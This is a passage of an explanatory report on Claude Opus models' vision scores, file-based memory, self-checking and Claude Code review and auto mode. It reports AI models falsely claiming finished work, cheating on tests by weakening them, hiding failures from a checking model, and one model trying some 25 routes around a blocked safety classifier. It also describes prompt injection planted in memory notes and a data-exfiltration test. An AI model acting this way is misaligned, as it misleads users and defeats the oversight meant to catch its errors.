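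*Chartographer* (2026) shows a similar weakness on charts. The researchers altered charts and, where a model had answered correctly about the original, measured how well it answered questions about the new version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.0% on questions that depended on the chart's text but only 52.4% on those requiring visual reasoning. Resolution may have been part of the problem, since that model still had the old image limits, but it handled text well, and text is usually the smallest detail in a chart.

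### How later Claude models compare

Opus 4.7's scores are not the best even among Claude models. Mythos Preview scored 92.5% on CharXiv with Python, and Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on most of the visual tests. For the Opus 4.8 report, Anthropic changed its grading for CharXiv and FigQA and graded the older models again, so some Opus 4.7 scores here differ slightly from those at launch:

| Test | Opus 4.7, no tools | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.7, Python | Opus 4.8, Python |
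|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 79.5% | 82.3% | 87.6% | 87.9% |
| CharXiv Reasoning | 81.3% | 80.5% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| LAB-Bench FigQA | 79.3% | 80.4% | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| ChartMuseum | 70.3% | 75.8% | 85.9% | 89.7% |
| ChartQAPro | 67.6% | 69.4% | 69.8% | 72.3% |

Opus 4.8 has the same image limits as Opus 4.7, so its gains must come from something other than resolution. The gains are small except on ChartMuseum, where training seems to have improved the kind of visual judgement that higher resolution alone doesn't provide.

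Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% on OSWorld, compared with the 78.0% that Anthropic published for Opus 4.7 in April, but part of the apparent gain comes from a better test setup. Before testing Opus 4.8, Anthropic fixed a fault in the zoom tool and raised the maximum output per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. It then retested earlier models and found that the scores it had reported for them were too low.

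Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports further gains in computer use over Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, the current Opus, 5.5, reads values from dense charts much more precisely without tools, and developers may no longer need the prompts they wrote to work around earlier models' weak vision. Cropping and other image tools still make it more accurate on the densest images.

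## Notes kept in files across sessions

Opus 4.7 keeps nothing from one session to the next, because using a model doesn't change its weights. If it seems to remember yesterday's work, some software has put text from yesterday into today's context window.

File-based memory is one way to supply that text. The model writes notes to files through tool calls during one session and gets them back in a later one. The files are plain text, so a person can read, correct or delete them, and a different model can use them.

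### The cycle of reading and writing

Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes how this works for programs that call the Messages API. In its example, a user asks for help with a customer's support ticket:

1. The model makes a tool call to list the memory directory.
2. The developer's software returns the names and sizes of two files, one with customer service guidelines and one with refund policies.
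3. The model opens the guidelines, which include a rule to address customers by their first name. It leaves the refund file closed.
4. The model works on the ticket with the guidelines in its context.

As it works, the model records anything worth keeping, such as a decision or an unfinished step. At the start of the next session, it lists the directory again and opens only the files it needs. The listing uses few tokens even if the files are long.

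For software projects that last many sessions, Anthropic recommends using the first session to create a progress log, a feature checklist and a pointer to the project's startup script before the main work begins. In each later session, Claude reads these files first and updates the log before finishing. Anthropic also advises working on one feature at a time and marking it complete only after an end-to-end test, because Claude will rely on the log in the next session to know what is finished.

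### Three ways to provide the files

| | Memory tool | Claude Code | Ordinary notes file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | The model | The user writes `CLAUDE.md`, and the model writes its own notes | The model, the user or both |
| Where it is | Wherever the developer's software puts it | On the user's computer, or in the project's shared code | In the project folder |
| What the model sees at the start | An instruction to look in the memory directory | `CLAUDE.md` and an index of its notes | Nothing, unless the prompt mentions the file |

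**The memory tool** works with every Claude model since Claude 4. Its version name, `memory_20250818`, contains a date in August 2025, eight months before Opus 4.7. Developers turn it on with one line in the request, and the model can then use six commands:

- `view` lists a directory or shows a file, or only some of its lines.
- `create` writes a new file.
- `str_replace` replaces a passage, which must occur exactly once in the file.
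- `insert` adds text after a given line.
- `delete` removes a file or a whole directory.
- `rename` renames or moves a file or directory.

As with other tool calls, the developer's software carries out these operations. It can map the directory name `/memories` to a folder, a database or encrypted storage. Developers have full control over the notes but must supply the code that handles each command. Anthropic provides ready-made code for Python and TypeScript that saves notes to a local folder. For agents that Anthropic hosts, developers can instead attach a memory store, and the model gets tools to search and edit it without further setup.

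When the tool is on, the API also adds instructions to the system prompt for the model to check the directory "before doing anything else" and to assume that its context could be reset at any moment. This gives the model a reason to save its progress as it works, since a session can end before it writes a summary.

Claude Code has two kinds of memory file. Users write the first, `CLAUDE.md`, which holds standing instructions such as how to run the tests. A project can have one that the whole team shares, and users can keep another for their own preferences. The second kind, auto memory, consists of notes the model writes for itself and is on by default in local sessions. Engineer's Codex, a newsletter for programmers, quotes Thariq Shihipar describing these notes as a "scratchpad" that Claude updates.

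Auto memory has an index called `MEMORY.md` and a separate file for each topic. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever comes first, at the start of every conversation, and the model opens topic files as needed. The notes stay on one machine, so a developer who moves from her desktop to her laptop mid-task won't have them, whereas a shared `CLAUDE.md` is copied along with the code.

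Neither file guarantees that the model will follow its instructions. Claude Code passes `CLAUDE.md` to the model as a message after the system prompt, and the model may not follow it, especially if the instructions are vague. For rules that must always hold, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is a command that Claude Code always runs at a fixed point.

An agent that can edit code can also keep notes in an ordinary file such as `NOTES.md`, without any special feature, and the team can review changes to it like any other change. The model won't necessarily look for the file, so the prompt should specify where it is and when to read and update it.

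### A two-session example

This example is invented, and its token counts are rough estimates.

On Monday, the developer with the invoice program asks Opus 4.7 to find every place where her code mishandles 29 February. The model reads 12 files of about 3,500 tokens each and finds the fault in three of them. It fixes two before she has to stop, then writes this note:

```
Leap-year fault: progress, Monday

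I fixed invoice_dates.py and payment_deadlines.py, and the tests pass. I still need to fix renewals.py, which has the same fault where it adds one year. I found no fault in the other nine files that handle dates.

In non-leap years, 29 February becomes 28 February, not 1 March, because the accountant's export groups invoices by month and a February contract therefore has to renew in February.

Question for the developer: correct old renewals as well?
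Run the tests with: make test-dates
```

On Tuesday she starts a new session and types "Finish the leap-year fix." The model reads the note, opens `renewals.py`, and opens one of the repaired files to copy the solution.

| | Tokens read on Tuesday |
|---|---|
| Without the note: all 12 files again | 42,000 |
| With the note: two files, plus about 500 tokens for the note and directory listing | 7,500 |
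| Saved | 34,500 |

At Opus 4.7's input price, the saving is about 17 cents. The extra files would also have stayed in the conversation, costing another 35 cents over 20 further requests at the cheaper rate for cached text. Writing the note cost about half a cent. The saving would be smaller if a quick search led the model straight to `renewals.py`.

The recorded decision probably matters more than the tokens. On Tuesday, the model could see from the repaired code that 29 February becomes 28 February, but not why. Many programmers would consider 1 March equally reasonable, and without the note the model might choose it for renewals and break the accountant's export.

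### Why not just use a long context or a summary?

Opus 4.7's context window of 1 million tokens could hold all 12 files many times over, but only for the length of a session. If a user reopens an old conversation, the model has to process all of it again. Reprocessing a conversation of 400,000 tokens with no cached copy costs $2 at list price before any new work begins.

Finding one detail in a very long text is also harder than finding it in a short note. Opus 4.7 scored far below Opus 4.6 on MRCR, which tests this kind of retrieval. Long contexts may cause fewer problems in coding. thezvi quotes one user who worked at 400,000 to 500,000 tokens without the model going off track, and who thought it handled long contexts much better than Opus 4.6.

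Compaction automatically summarizes a long conversation so that work can continue when the context window is nearly full. The summary can omit details that seemed minor at the time, whereas a note in a file stays the same until someone changes it. For long-running agents, Anthropic suggests using both compaction, to keep the conversation short, and memory files, to store anything that must not be lost.

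After a compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's main `CLAUDE.md` from disk, so its instructions return in full. Instructions that the user gave only in conversation may be lost, and Anthropic advises moving them to `CLAUDE.md`.

Other companies' models can use the same approach. The Spring AI Community, which builds add-ons for a Java programming framework, offers tools with the same six operations. It recommends using conversation history for the current task and memory files for facts an agent will need again next week or next month.

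### What Anthropic claimed for Opus 4.7

Anthropic made three similar claims at launch. In its announcement, Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 remembers important notes across long work and uses them to start new tasks, which therefore "need less up-front context". In its guide for Claude Code users, Anthropic said that the model carries context across sessions "more reliably" than Opus 4.6. The *Model Migration Guide* says that an agent with a scratchpad, notes file or memory store should get better at writing notes and at using them in later tasks.

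None of these claims includes a figure. Any model that reads a good note needs less explanation, so Opus 4.6 would also provide most of the saving in the invoice example. Anthropic claims that Opus 4.7 writes more useful notes and uses them better.

Opus 4.7 calls tools less often than Opus 4.6, and because reading or writing a note takes a tool call, it may use its notes less. The instruction that the API adds with the memory tool should counteract this. An ordinary notes file comes with no such instruction, so developers should explicitly ask the model to read and write notes. The model takes instructions literally, which should help.

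### Has anyone measured the improvement?

No published test seems to isolate file-based memory. Thezvi's rundown of the capability results in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7 covers long texts, research, computer use and much else, but no test of notes in files. The equivalent report on Opus 4.8 has sections on long context, web research and teams of agents, but none on file-based memory.

The most relevant result may be from Vending-Bench, in which a model tries to make money running a simulated vending-machine business over a long period. At high effort, Opus 4.7 ended with $7,971, no improvement on the $8,018 for Opus 4.6. At a higher effort level, it ended with $10,937. That improvement could come from keeping better track of earlier decisions, but it could also come from better pricing or planning.

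Mem0's *Evaluating Claude Opus 4.7's Memory on Complex Multi-Step Tasks* is less relevant than its title suggests. Mem0, which sells memory software for AI agents, gave both models five programming problems with five steps each. The first step set a firm constraint, such as a 200-millisecond limit on a database change. The last step presented a tempting proposal that would break the constraint. Opus 4.6 judged whether each answer respected it.

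Opus 4.7 failed two of the five problems in each of two runs, while Opus 4.6 failed all five both times. Opus 4.7 was also more than twice as fast and cost about a third less per problem. Opus 4.6 broke the original constraint even though it mentioned it slightly more often than Opus 4.7 did.

This tests consistency within a single response. All the information was in the prompt or in what the model had just written, with no files or second session, so a model could do well on the test and still write useless notes.

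Mem0's later runs also weaken the headline result. Mem0 tried to run Opus 4.7 on the same problems at three effort levels through OpenRouter, then discovered that OpenRouter had ignored the setting. The 15 runs were in effect repeats of the first test, and the model failed 10 of them (67%), compared with 40% in the first test. The model failed one problem all three times after passing it twice before.

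When Mem0 repeated three of the problems through Anthropic's API, where the effort setting worked, the model passed all three at the lowest level and failed two at xhigh. Mem0 ran each problem only once at each level, so the difference is probably noise, but it gives no reason to expect that higher effort makes the model keep to its earlier findings.

There is little evidence from users. One person quoted by thezvi wrote that much of his setup had become unnecessary, partly because Opus 4.7 was "actually reading" his `CLAUDE.md`. Claude Code loads that file automatically for every model, so he presumably meant that Opus 4.7 followed it more closely. This fits the model's tendency to take instructions more literally, but it concerns text written by a person rather than by the model.

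A proper test would give Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the same project over several sessions and then swap their notes. If Opus 4.6 did better with Opus 4.7's notes than with its own, that would show that Opus 4.7 writes better notes. To test how well each model uses notes, the testers would give both models identical notes and compare how much each improved over a run without notes. Without that baseline, Opus 4.7 would appear to have better memory because it is better at programming.

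Anthropic's claim is plausible but unproven until somebody runs such a test. It isn't a strong reason to switch models, although teams that already use notes can easily check it on their own projects.

### When notes go wrong

A wrong note can affect every session that reads it, while a wrong answer usually affects only one. In the invoice example, if a colleague repairs `renewals.py` on Monday evening, the note will still list it as unfinished on Tuesday, and the model may waste time on it or add a second, conflicting repair.

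The best remedy is to treat notes about code as claims to check. Users can prompt the model to look at the current file and run the tests before it acts on a note. Claude Code also adds the time of writing to each memory file that has a header, so the user and the model can see how old a note is. Age is only a hint about accuracy, since a note can be wrong after an hour or still correct after a year.

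Anthropic suggests periodically deleting memory tool files that haven't been accessed for a long time. This removes unused notes but leaves any false ones that the model reads often.

Models and people tend to record what they did and leave out why. The note "Use 28 February" is enough to finish the renewals work, but a model reading it in a later session can't tell whether the rule still applies after the accountant changes her export. Developers can influence what the model writes with a short instruction such as "For each decision, record the reason and the alternative you rejected." Asking for failed attempts is also useful, since the finished code contains no trace of them and the model may otherwise repeat them in the next session.

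An agent that adds to its notes every day and never removes anything ends up with a store that is slow to search and full of contradictions. In Claude Code, anything in `MEMORY.md` beyond the first 200 lines or 25 KB also doesn't load in the next session, even if it is the most recent and important entry. Claude Code now measures the file after each write, reminds the model to shorten it as it nears the limit, and returns an error once it is over.

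A full index of 25 KB is roughly 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, so it also adds about 3 or 4 cents to the start of every session. That cost is acceptable if the notes are still useful.

Anthropic's sample instruction for the memory tool is to keep the folder up to date, delete what is no longer relevant and create new files only when necessary. Developers can also restrict notes to one topic and cap file size. Anthropic recommends keeping `CLAUDE.md` under 200 lines because the model follows longer files less well. If two instructions conflict, the model may follow either one.

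Anthropic says that Claude "usually refuses" to write sensitive information to memory files, and advises developers who need a stronger guarantee to have their own software remove it before saving. Otherwise, a customer's bank details or a password in a test file could stay on the disk for months. Claude Code's automatic cleanup deletes old session transcripts but not memory files, so users who want private notes removed have to open the folder with the `/memory` command and delete them.

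Programs with many users need separate storage for each user, so that one customer's notes never reach another's session. The software must also reject any path that leads out of the memory directory. In `/memories/../passwords.txt`, the two dots mean "go up one level", so a program without this check would open a file outside that directory. Some of Anthropic's sample code omits the check for brevity, so it isn't safe to use unchanged.

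### Instructions planted by an attacker

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. Without memory, the attack normally ends with the session. If the model copies the instructions into its notes, it will read them in later sessions as its own record of earlier work.

In the invoice program, a supplier's PDF might contain a line in tiny white type saying that the company's policy is to send copies of all invoices to a certain address. A model that saves this as a policy may follow it a month later. By then nobody remembers the PDF and the new session contains nothing suspicious, so the attack is hard to trace.

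Related attacks have worked on older Claude models. In a test described by VentureBeat, the security company PromptArmor put a file with hidden instructions, disguised as a harmless guide, in a folder that Anthropic's Cowork agent could read. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus 4.5 both sent private data from the folder to the attacker through Anthropic's own API, which the security settings allowed. The planted file was an ordinary document, not a memory file, but a model reads both in the same way.

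Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 resists prompt injection better than Opus 4.6. It found Opus 4.7's successor, Opus 4.8, somewhat less robust, although additional safeguards closed the gap in practice. Neither finding is about instructions in memory, and a model that resists most attacks can still save instructions from a successful attack to its memory files.

Anthropic's security advice for the memory tool covers sensitive data, file sizes, expiry and unsafe paths, but not malicious instructions planted in memory files. This is a serious omission, because developers who follow all the advice could reasonably believe they had dealt with the main risks.

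Claude Code has some protection for users who download somebody else's code. If a project's instruction files import text from outside the project folder, Claude Code lists the imported files and asks the user to approve them before loading them. The user must also trust a project before its settings can set where auto memory is stored. These checks don't stop the model from writing a bad note after reading a malicious page.

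Developers can reduce the risk in several ways:

- Record where each note came from, and keep notes that derive from web pages or emails apart from the user's own instructions.
- Let agents read shared memory but not write to it, or have a person approve changes.
- Scan new notes for invisible characters, requests for passwords and similar warning signs. Attackers can rephrase their instructions, so a scan will miss some of them.
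- Require approval for payments, outgoing messages and other actions that would do damage, whatever the notes contain.

The last measure is the most dependable because it still works when the model has been fooled. Asking users to watch for odd behaviour is a poor substitute. Willison, who coined "prompt injection", objected to that advice for Cowork because many of its users aren't programmers.

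### Changes since April 2026

The basic cycle has stayed the same, and most of the changes have been in Claude Code. According to Anthropic and its current documentation, these versions all added something for memory or instruction files after Opus 4.7 came out:

| Claude Code version | Addition |
|---|---|
| 2.1.206 | Proposes cuts to a shared `CLAUDE.md` |
| 2.1.214 | Records when the model last wrote a memory file |
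| 2.1.277 | Reads `AGENTS.md`, the instruction file many other coding agents use |
| 2.1.283 | Checks instruction files for outdated or conflicting content |
| 2.1.309 | Limits the size of instruction files that load during a session |

An earlier version of Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* listed build commands, debugging insights and notes on the code's architecture as things for the model to save. The model now skips anything it can work out from the code. It saves facts about the user, corrections the user has made, decisions and deadlines, and pointers to outside information such as a bug tracker.

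This change is sensible because a description of the code goes out of date whenever somebody edits the code, and the model can always read the current version. It can't recover a deadline or the accountant's preference from the code. However, the model may have to explore the code again in each session, which loses part of the token saving. Under the new rules, the automatic notes for the invoice program would probably keep the decision about 28 February but drop the list of files. A developer who wants that list can ask for a separate progress log.

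With a context window of 1 million tokens, Claude Code loads up to 200,000 characters from a subdirectory's instruction file on Opus 4.6, but only 150,000 on later models. This is probably because Opus 4.7 and its successors split the same text into more tokens.

Notes written by Opus 4.7 remain usable after a move to a newer model because they are only text. Standing instructions are worth reviewing after the move, since a rule added to correct a habit of Opus 4.7 may be unnecessary on Opus 5.5 or may make it overcorrect. Claude Code's newer check looks for such rules and changes them only after the user approves the edits.

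## Checking its own work during long coding runs

A note that the tests pass helps the next session only if the model ran the tests and reported the result honestly. At launch, Anthropic claimed progress on checking, saying that Opus 4.7 "devises ways to verify its own outputs before reporting back", a behaviour usually called self-verification.

Self-checking is trained behaviour, so developers can't switch it on or off. Raising the effort level tends to produce more of it, and developers can ask for it in a prompt, but neither guarantees that the model will check a particular result. The API response has no field that records whether it did. To find out, a user has to read the tool calls and see whether the model ran anything after its last edit.

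### Five ways to check

The word covers several activities, which catch different mistakes. The examples below use the invoice program.

| Check | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for faults in the plan | The model notices, before editing anything, that moving 29 February to 1 March would break the monthly export | Faults that appear only when the code runs |
| Writing and running tests | It tests a contract that starts on 29 February 2028 | Cases the model didn't think of |
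| Comparing with a reference | It runs the old and new code on last year's invoices and compares the totals | Mistakes that the old code also makes |
| Looking at the finished page | It turns an invoice into an image and sees that the margin cuts off the total | Wrong numbers that look normal |
| Re-reading the code | It finds a debugging line it forgot to remove | Anything it misunderstood the first time |

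Tests, comparisons and rendered pages give the model information it didn't write itself. Planning and re-reading rely entirely on its own judgement.

Opus 4.7 calls tools less often than Opus 4.6. Running a test requires a tool call but re-reading code already in the context doesn't, so without instructions the model may only think about whether its code is right when it could have run it. Anthropic advises users who want more tool use to explain when and why the model should use a tool.

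### Why long runs need checks

Suppose a run has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of a run with no errors is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

Now suppose that the model checks every step, and finds and repairs 70% of its errors. The chance that an error survives falls from 2% to 0.6% per step, and 0.994²⁰ is about 89%. The benefit is larger in longer runs:

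| Steps | Error-free runs without checks | Error-free runs with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 89% |
| 50 | 36% | 74% |
| 100 | 13% | 55% |

These numbers are only illustrative, since Anthropic didn't specify in its launch claim how often Opus 4.7 checks its work or how many errors it catches. The calculation also assumes that all steps are equally reliable, that any error spoils the run, and that repairs never do harm. If checking led the model to break one correct step in 500, the figure for 20 steps would fall from 89% to 85%.

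The least realistic assumption is that the check has the same chance of catching every error. If the model misunderstands the request, its tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and the wrong code will pass them. Suppose half of the errors are of this kind, and the checks catch none of these but still catch 70% of the rest. Then only 77% of 20-step runs are free of errors.

Repeating a check has the same problem. Two independent checks that each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91%, raising the share of error-free runs from 89% to 96%. If the second check misses the same errors as the first, the share stays at 89%, and the user still pays for the second check.

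### Coding benchmarks

Opus 4.7 is clearly better than Opus 4.6 at finishing programming tasks. The SWE-bench scores below come from *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, and the maker of the Cursor code editor supplied the CursorBench scores for Anthropic's launch page.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 real programming problems that engineers confirmed as solvable) | 80.8% | 87.6% |
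| SWE-bench Pro (harder problems with changes to several files) | 53.4% | 64.3% |
| CursorBench | 58% | Over 70% |

A model can do well on SWE-bench by remembering a published solution. Anthropic found signs of this on some problems, but says Opus 4.7 keeps its lead over Opus 4.6 with those problems excluded.

The benchmarks grade the finished code, so these scores don't show that Opus 4.7 checks its work more. A model can also score higher by making fewer mistakes in the first place. To measure checking directly, Anthropic would have to count how often each model ran tests, found a fault and repaired it, which it could do from the transcripts.

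FrontierSWE, a benchmark from the company Proximal, gives a weak hint that self-checking helps. It has 17 very large engineering problems, such as building a database server, and allows 20 hours for each. It ranks models by both their average and their best result over five attempts, and a lower rank is better. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7's mean rank was 4.15 by average result, compared with 4.94 for Opus 4.6, and 3.68 by best result, compared with 4.09. The rank by average result improved more, as we would expect if Opus 4.7 had fewer bad runs, possibly because it checks its work.

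But ranks depend on which other models take part. Anthropic also says that all the models ran at xhigh, which Opus 4.6 doesn't have.

### What early testers said

The most direct support for the claim comes from customers who tried the model before release. Anthropic published 28 of their statements on its launch page, and several describe checks:

- Clarence Huang, a vice president at a financial technology company, said that the model catches its own logical faults while planning.
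- Joe Haddad of Vercel, which hosts websites, said that it does proofs on systems code before starting work. He had not seen earlier Claude models do this.
- Leo Tchourakov, whose company makes the Factory coding agents, reported "more reliable follow-through on validation steps" and a 10% to 15% rise in task success.
- Sean Ward, a chief executive, said that the model built a text-to-speech engine in the programming language Rust. It then played the engine's output to a speech recogniser to verify that it matched an existing Python version.

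Ward's example is the most useful because it specifies the check and his company published the code for others to inspect. It also fits the word "devises", since using a speech recogniser is an inventive way for a model that outputs only text to test audio. A recogniser can confirm that the words are intelligible, but not that the voice sounds natural.

Tchourakov comes closest to saying that Opus 4.7 checks its work more than its predecessor, but his percentage measures finished tasks. Anthropic also selected these customers' praise for an advertisement, so the page wouldn't include a tester who saw the model skip an obvious check.

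### Independent tests

Independent studies from 2026 have tested self-checking only indirectly. In some of Mehta's runs, a browser testing tool let the model open and use the application it had built. The tool barely changed how many builds worked the first time, but it raised the median cost by $1.28 at high effort and $2.26 at xhigh.

The tool may have missed most of the failures at high effort, which occurred during installation and startup. A model that already has the application running in its own browser may never encounter those problems.

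Sun and colleagues saw Claude Sonnet 5 check its work more at higher effort, but the extra checking was similarly wasted on easy tasks. More checks are worth running only if they test for mistakes the model is likely to make.

### False reports of success

Running tests doesn't help the user if the model then reports a failure as a success. Users who tried Opus 4.7 before release noticed this problem. According to the blog post on the system card, Anthropic reports that the model "occasionally misleads users about its prior actions", especially by claiming to have finished a task it hadn't fully completed. thezvi, who also read the report, rates Opus 4.7 as more honest than Opus 4.6 but much less honest than Mythos Preview.

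The best measurements are in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8, which compares several models on the same tests. In one, the model receives the record of a coding session that went partly wrong, such as one where a test still fails, a requested feature is missing, or the model made a design decision without asking. A user then asks for a summary of the work, sometimes adding that it looks like a great job. The user doesn't ask about problems, so the model has to mention them unprompted.

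Opus 4.8 failed to mention the important events in 3.7% of cases and Mythos Preview in 27.6%. Anthropic calls this a five-fold difference, but it is more than seven-fold, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. Anthropic also says Opus 4.8's improvement over Opus 4.7 was almost as large as its improvement over Mythos Preview, so Opus 4.7 seems to have left out something important in between a sixth and a quarter of its summaries. Sonnet 4.6, an older and cheaper model, did much worse than either.

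Three other tests measure whether a model checks before it answers:

- **Tracing code.** Anthropic wrote small programs that mislead the reader. For example, a function might silently reduce a number that another part of the program passes to it. Opus 4.7 gave the wrong answer 25% of the time because it guessed instead of following the code through several files. That was still better than every earlier Claude model in the test.
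- **Checking an example.** A user quotes a command from a teammate that is subtly wrong, and the model has the tools to test it. On this and a related test, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 did more than ten times better than Opus 4.7.
- **Flawed data.** The data contains broken measurements, and the existing code counts them as zero. The usual failure is that the model notices the fault and reports the resulting number anyway. Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model that never did this.

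The last result shows that noticing a problem and reporting it are separate skills. In a long run, an agent might find a fault at step 12 but omit it from its summary at step 60.

Anthropic calls these "toy" evaluations and warns that they are much shorter than the sessions in which such failures are most likely. In the summary test, the model also had to describe a session it hadn't produced. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often Opus 4.7 misreports its own long runs, but they show that its final message isn't reliable evidence that the work is finished.

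### Tests passed by shortcuts

A report that all the tests pass can be true and still mislead, because instead of doing the work, a model can delete a test, weaken it, or write code that returns the expected answer only for the case being tested.

Anthropic measured this with coding tasks that no honest solution could complete, and counted how often each model tried to cheat. It then repeated the tasks with an added instruction against cheating. The blog post lists the results:

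| Model | Cheated by default | Cheated with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Without the instruction, Opus 4.7 was no better than the two models before it, but with the instruction it cheated a third as often as Opus 4.6, which fits its habit of taking instructions literally. The test was probably small, since every figure is a multiple of 2.5%. That suggests 40 attempts per model, so a rate of 12.5% would be only five attempts. The tasks were impossible by design, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work, where an honest solution is usually available.

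For long runs, developers would do better to keep only the parts of the instruction that tell the model to report failures honestly and leave the tests alone. The blog post recommends giving the full instruction to every agent that writes code, but the full version also forbids the model to run any command or change any file without an explicit request. A model that obeyed literally couldn't write a new test or run an old one on its own initiative. Anthropic tested the instruction as a whole, though, so the short version might work less well.

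A separate program that checks the work isn't always safe from manipulation either. Anthropic describes a session in which another language model read the end of Opus 4.8's transcript and kept it working while tests were failing. Opus 4.8 decided that the failures didn't matter. It planned to stop writing "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the old failures out of the part the other model could see. Anthropic calls such attempts very rare. The safest check is a test that runs outside the agent's environment, where the agent can't edit the test or choose what the checker sees.

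### Can a model find its own mistakes?

The main objection to self-verification is that the same model does the work and checks it. If it lacks a fact or tends to use a wrong method, it will probably have the same flaw when it reviews the result.

Self-correction first looked promising in 2023. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan and colleagues had a model write an answer, criticise it and revise it, and reported large average gains across seven tasks. The gains were small in mathematics, where the model often failed to detect its errors.

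Later that year, Huang and colleagues argued against the idea in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to review their own answers with no outside help. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. They also pointed out that some earlier studies reporting success had used the correct answers, which a real user doesn't have, to decide when the model should stop revising.

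Results were different for programs the model could run. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen et al., 2023) reported improvements of up to 12% on tasks with unit tests, which are small tests of individual parts of a program. On database queries without such tests, the improvement was only 2% to 3%.

Later research weakened this objection. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind taught models to correct themselves using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* reported a gain of 15.6 percentage points in self-correction on a harder mathematics test. The 2023 result describes models that nobody had trained to correct themselves, so it would be wrong to apply it directly to Opus 4.7.

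Some evidence suggests that Opus 4.7 is slightly generous when judging Claude's work. Anthropic had models score records of an AI agent's work for safe behaviour and told them that either Claude or another company's model had produced each one. In one version of the test, Opus 4.7 scored the work about 0.4 points higher on a 0 to 10 scale when told it was Claude's. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias.

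The effect is small, but the test may understate it. A small Claude model had written all of the records, and thezvi objects that Claude can recognise such text whatever the label says. If he is right, the grader may have favoured every record, and comparing the labels wouldn't reveal it. The test also measures favouritism rather than the ability to find bugs.

The best reply to the objection is that the model can check code by running it rather than by introspection. If a test expects 28 February and the program returns 1 March, the model doesn't need good judgement to see the failure. That makes self-verification more believable for code than for a legal opinion or a market report.

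Tests are a weaker check when the model writes both the tests and the code. It can wrongly expect 1 March in both places, and the test will pass. The result then shows only that the code does what the model expected, not that the expectation was correct. Tests that a person wrote, or that existed before the task began, are better protection.

A model also has to use the checks available to it. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, includes five examples in which the model fell short of a human researcher, and in two of them it skipped an easy verification step. Because the newer model still skipped checks, users of Opus 4.7 should ask for important ones explicitly.

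### A second opinion with /ultrareview

Anthropic added a command called `/ultrareview` to Claude Code on the day it released Opus 4.7. The command starts a separate review of a set of changes. This review isn't part of the model's own checking, and Claude never starts it by itself.

The command is now called `/code-review ultra`, and the old name still works for users who have access. According to Anthropic, it runs several reviewer agents in parallel on Anthropic's servers to examine the changes. The system reports a bug only after reproducing it independently. The user can keep working and usually gets the findings in 5 to 15 minutes.

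Separate reviewers address part of the objection to self-checking, because they aren't continuing the session that produced the mistake. They may still miss some of the same bugs as the author if they run on a similar model. Reproducing each bug should reduce false alarms, but it can't find a bug that every reviewer missed. It might also exclude real bugs that are hard to trigger, such as ones that depend on exact timing.

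A review normally costs $5 to $25 in usage credits, on top of the subscription. Pro and Max subscribers get three free reviews, which don't renew. By comparison, the invoice repair at the start cost less than $2 at list price, so a paid review makes sense for a change to payment code but not for a typo in a heading. The ordinary `/code-review` command runs locally and is better suited to small changes.

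Some practical limits apply:

- By default, a review of a branch can cover up to 500 changed files and 8,000 changed lines.
- The service isn't available through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, or to organisations that have turned off data retention. Claude Code runs a local review for them instead.
- A review that the user stops early returns no findings. It still uses up a free run, or costs money for the part that ran.
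- In automated scripts, the exit code 0 means only that the review finished. A script that treats 0 as "no bugs" will approve faulty code, so it has to read the findings.

### Auto mode

Claude Code normally asks for permission before it changes files or runs commands. These requests interrupt long runs, and a developer who leaves for lunch may return to find the agent waiting for permission to run a test.

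In auto mode, Claude makes permission decisions for the user. Anthropic extended the mode to Max subscribers with the release of Opus 4.7 and describes it as less risky than skipping all permission requests. Anthropic's release-day guide recommends it for long tasks when the user trusts the model to work safely and has given it the full context at the start.

A separate program, called a safety classifier, judges whether the agent's proposed actions are acceptable. In an incident that thezvi quotes from Anthropic's report, the classifier was out of service while another model, Mythos Preview, was moving some code, so the model couldn't get approval for routine commands. Over about 70 exchanges, it tried roughly 25 ways around the block, and finally tried to change the user's personal configuration files so that it could run any command. thezvi lists working around restrictions among Opus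 4.7's rare failures too.

Auto mode makes self-verification easier because the agent can run its tests without waiting for approval, but it doesn't make the results more accurate. The classifier might stop a command that deletes a database, but it is unlikely to stop one that saves the wrong renewal date. With fewer interruptions, the user also has fewer chances to notice that the agent has misunderstood the task.

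### Why a review prompt can hide bugs

Many teams tell their review software to report only serious problems, because long lists of minor complaints waste time. With Opus 4.7, this instruction can noticeably reduce the number of bugs the model reports, even if it finds as many as before.

This happens because Opus 4.7 follows the instruction literally. Suppose a change contains ten real bugs, two of them severe, and both models find all ten. Opus 4.6 might apply "only severe bugs" loosely and report six, while Opus 4.7 reports only the two severe ones. A team counting reported bugs would see recall, the share of real bugs in the report, fall from 60% to 20%, and might conclude that the new model is worse at review.

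The available evidence suggests that Opus 4.7 is better at finding bugs. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, said on Anthropic's launch page that recall, the share of real bugs found, rose by over 10% with Opus 4.7. Precision, the share of reported bugs that are real, stayed about the same. This is another customer statement, but it shows the model can report more bugs when the prompt lets it.

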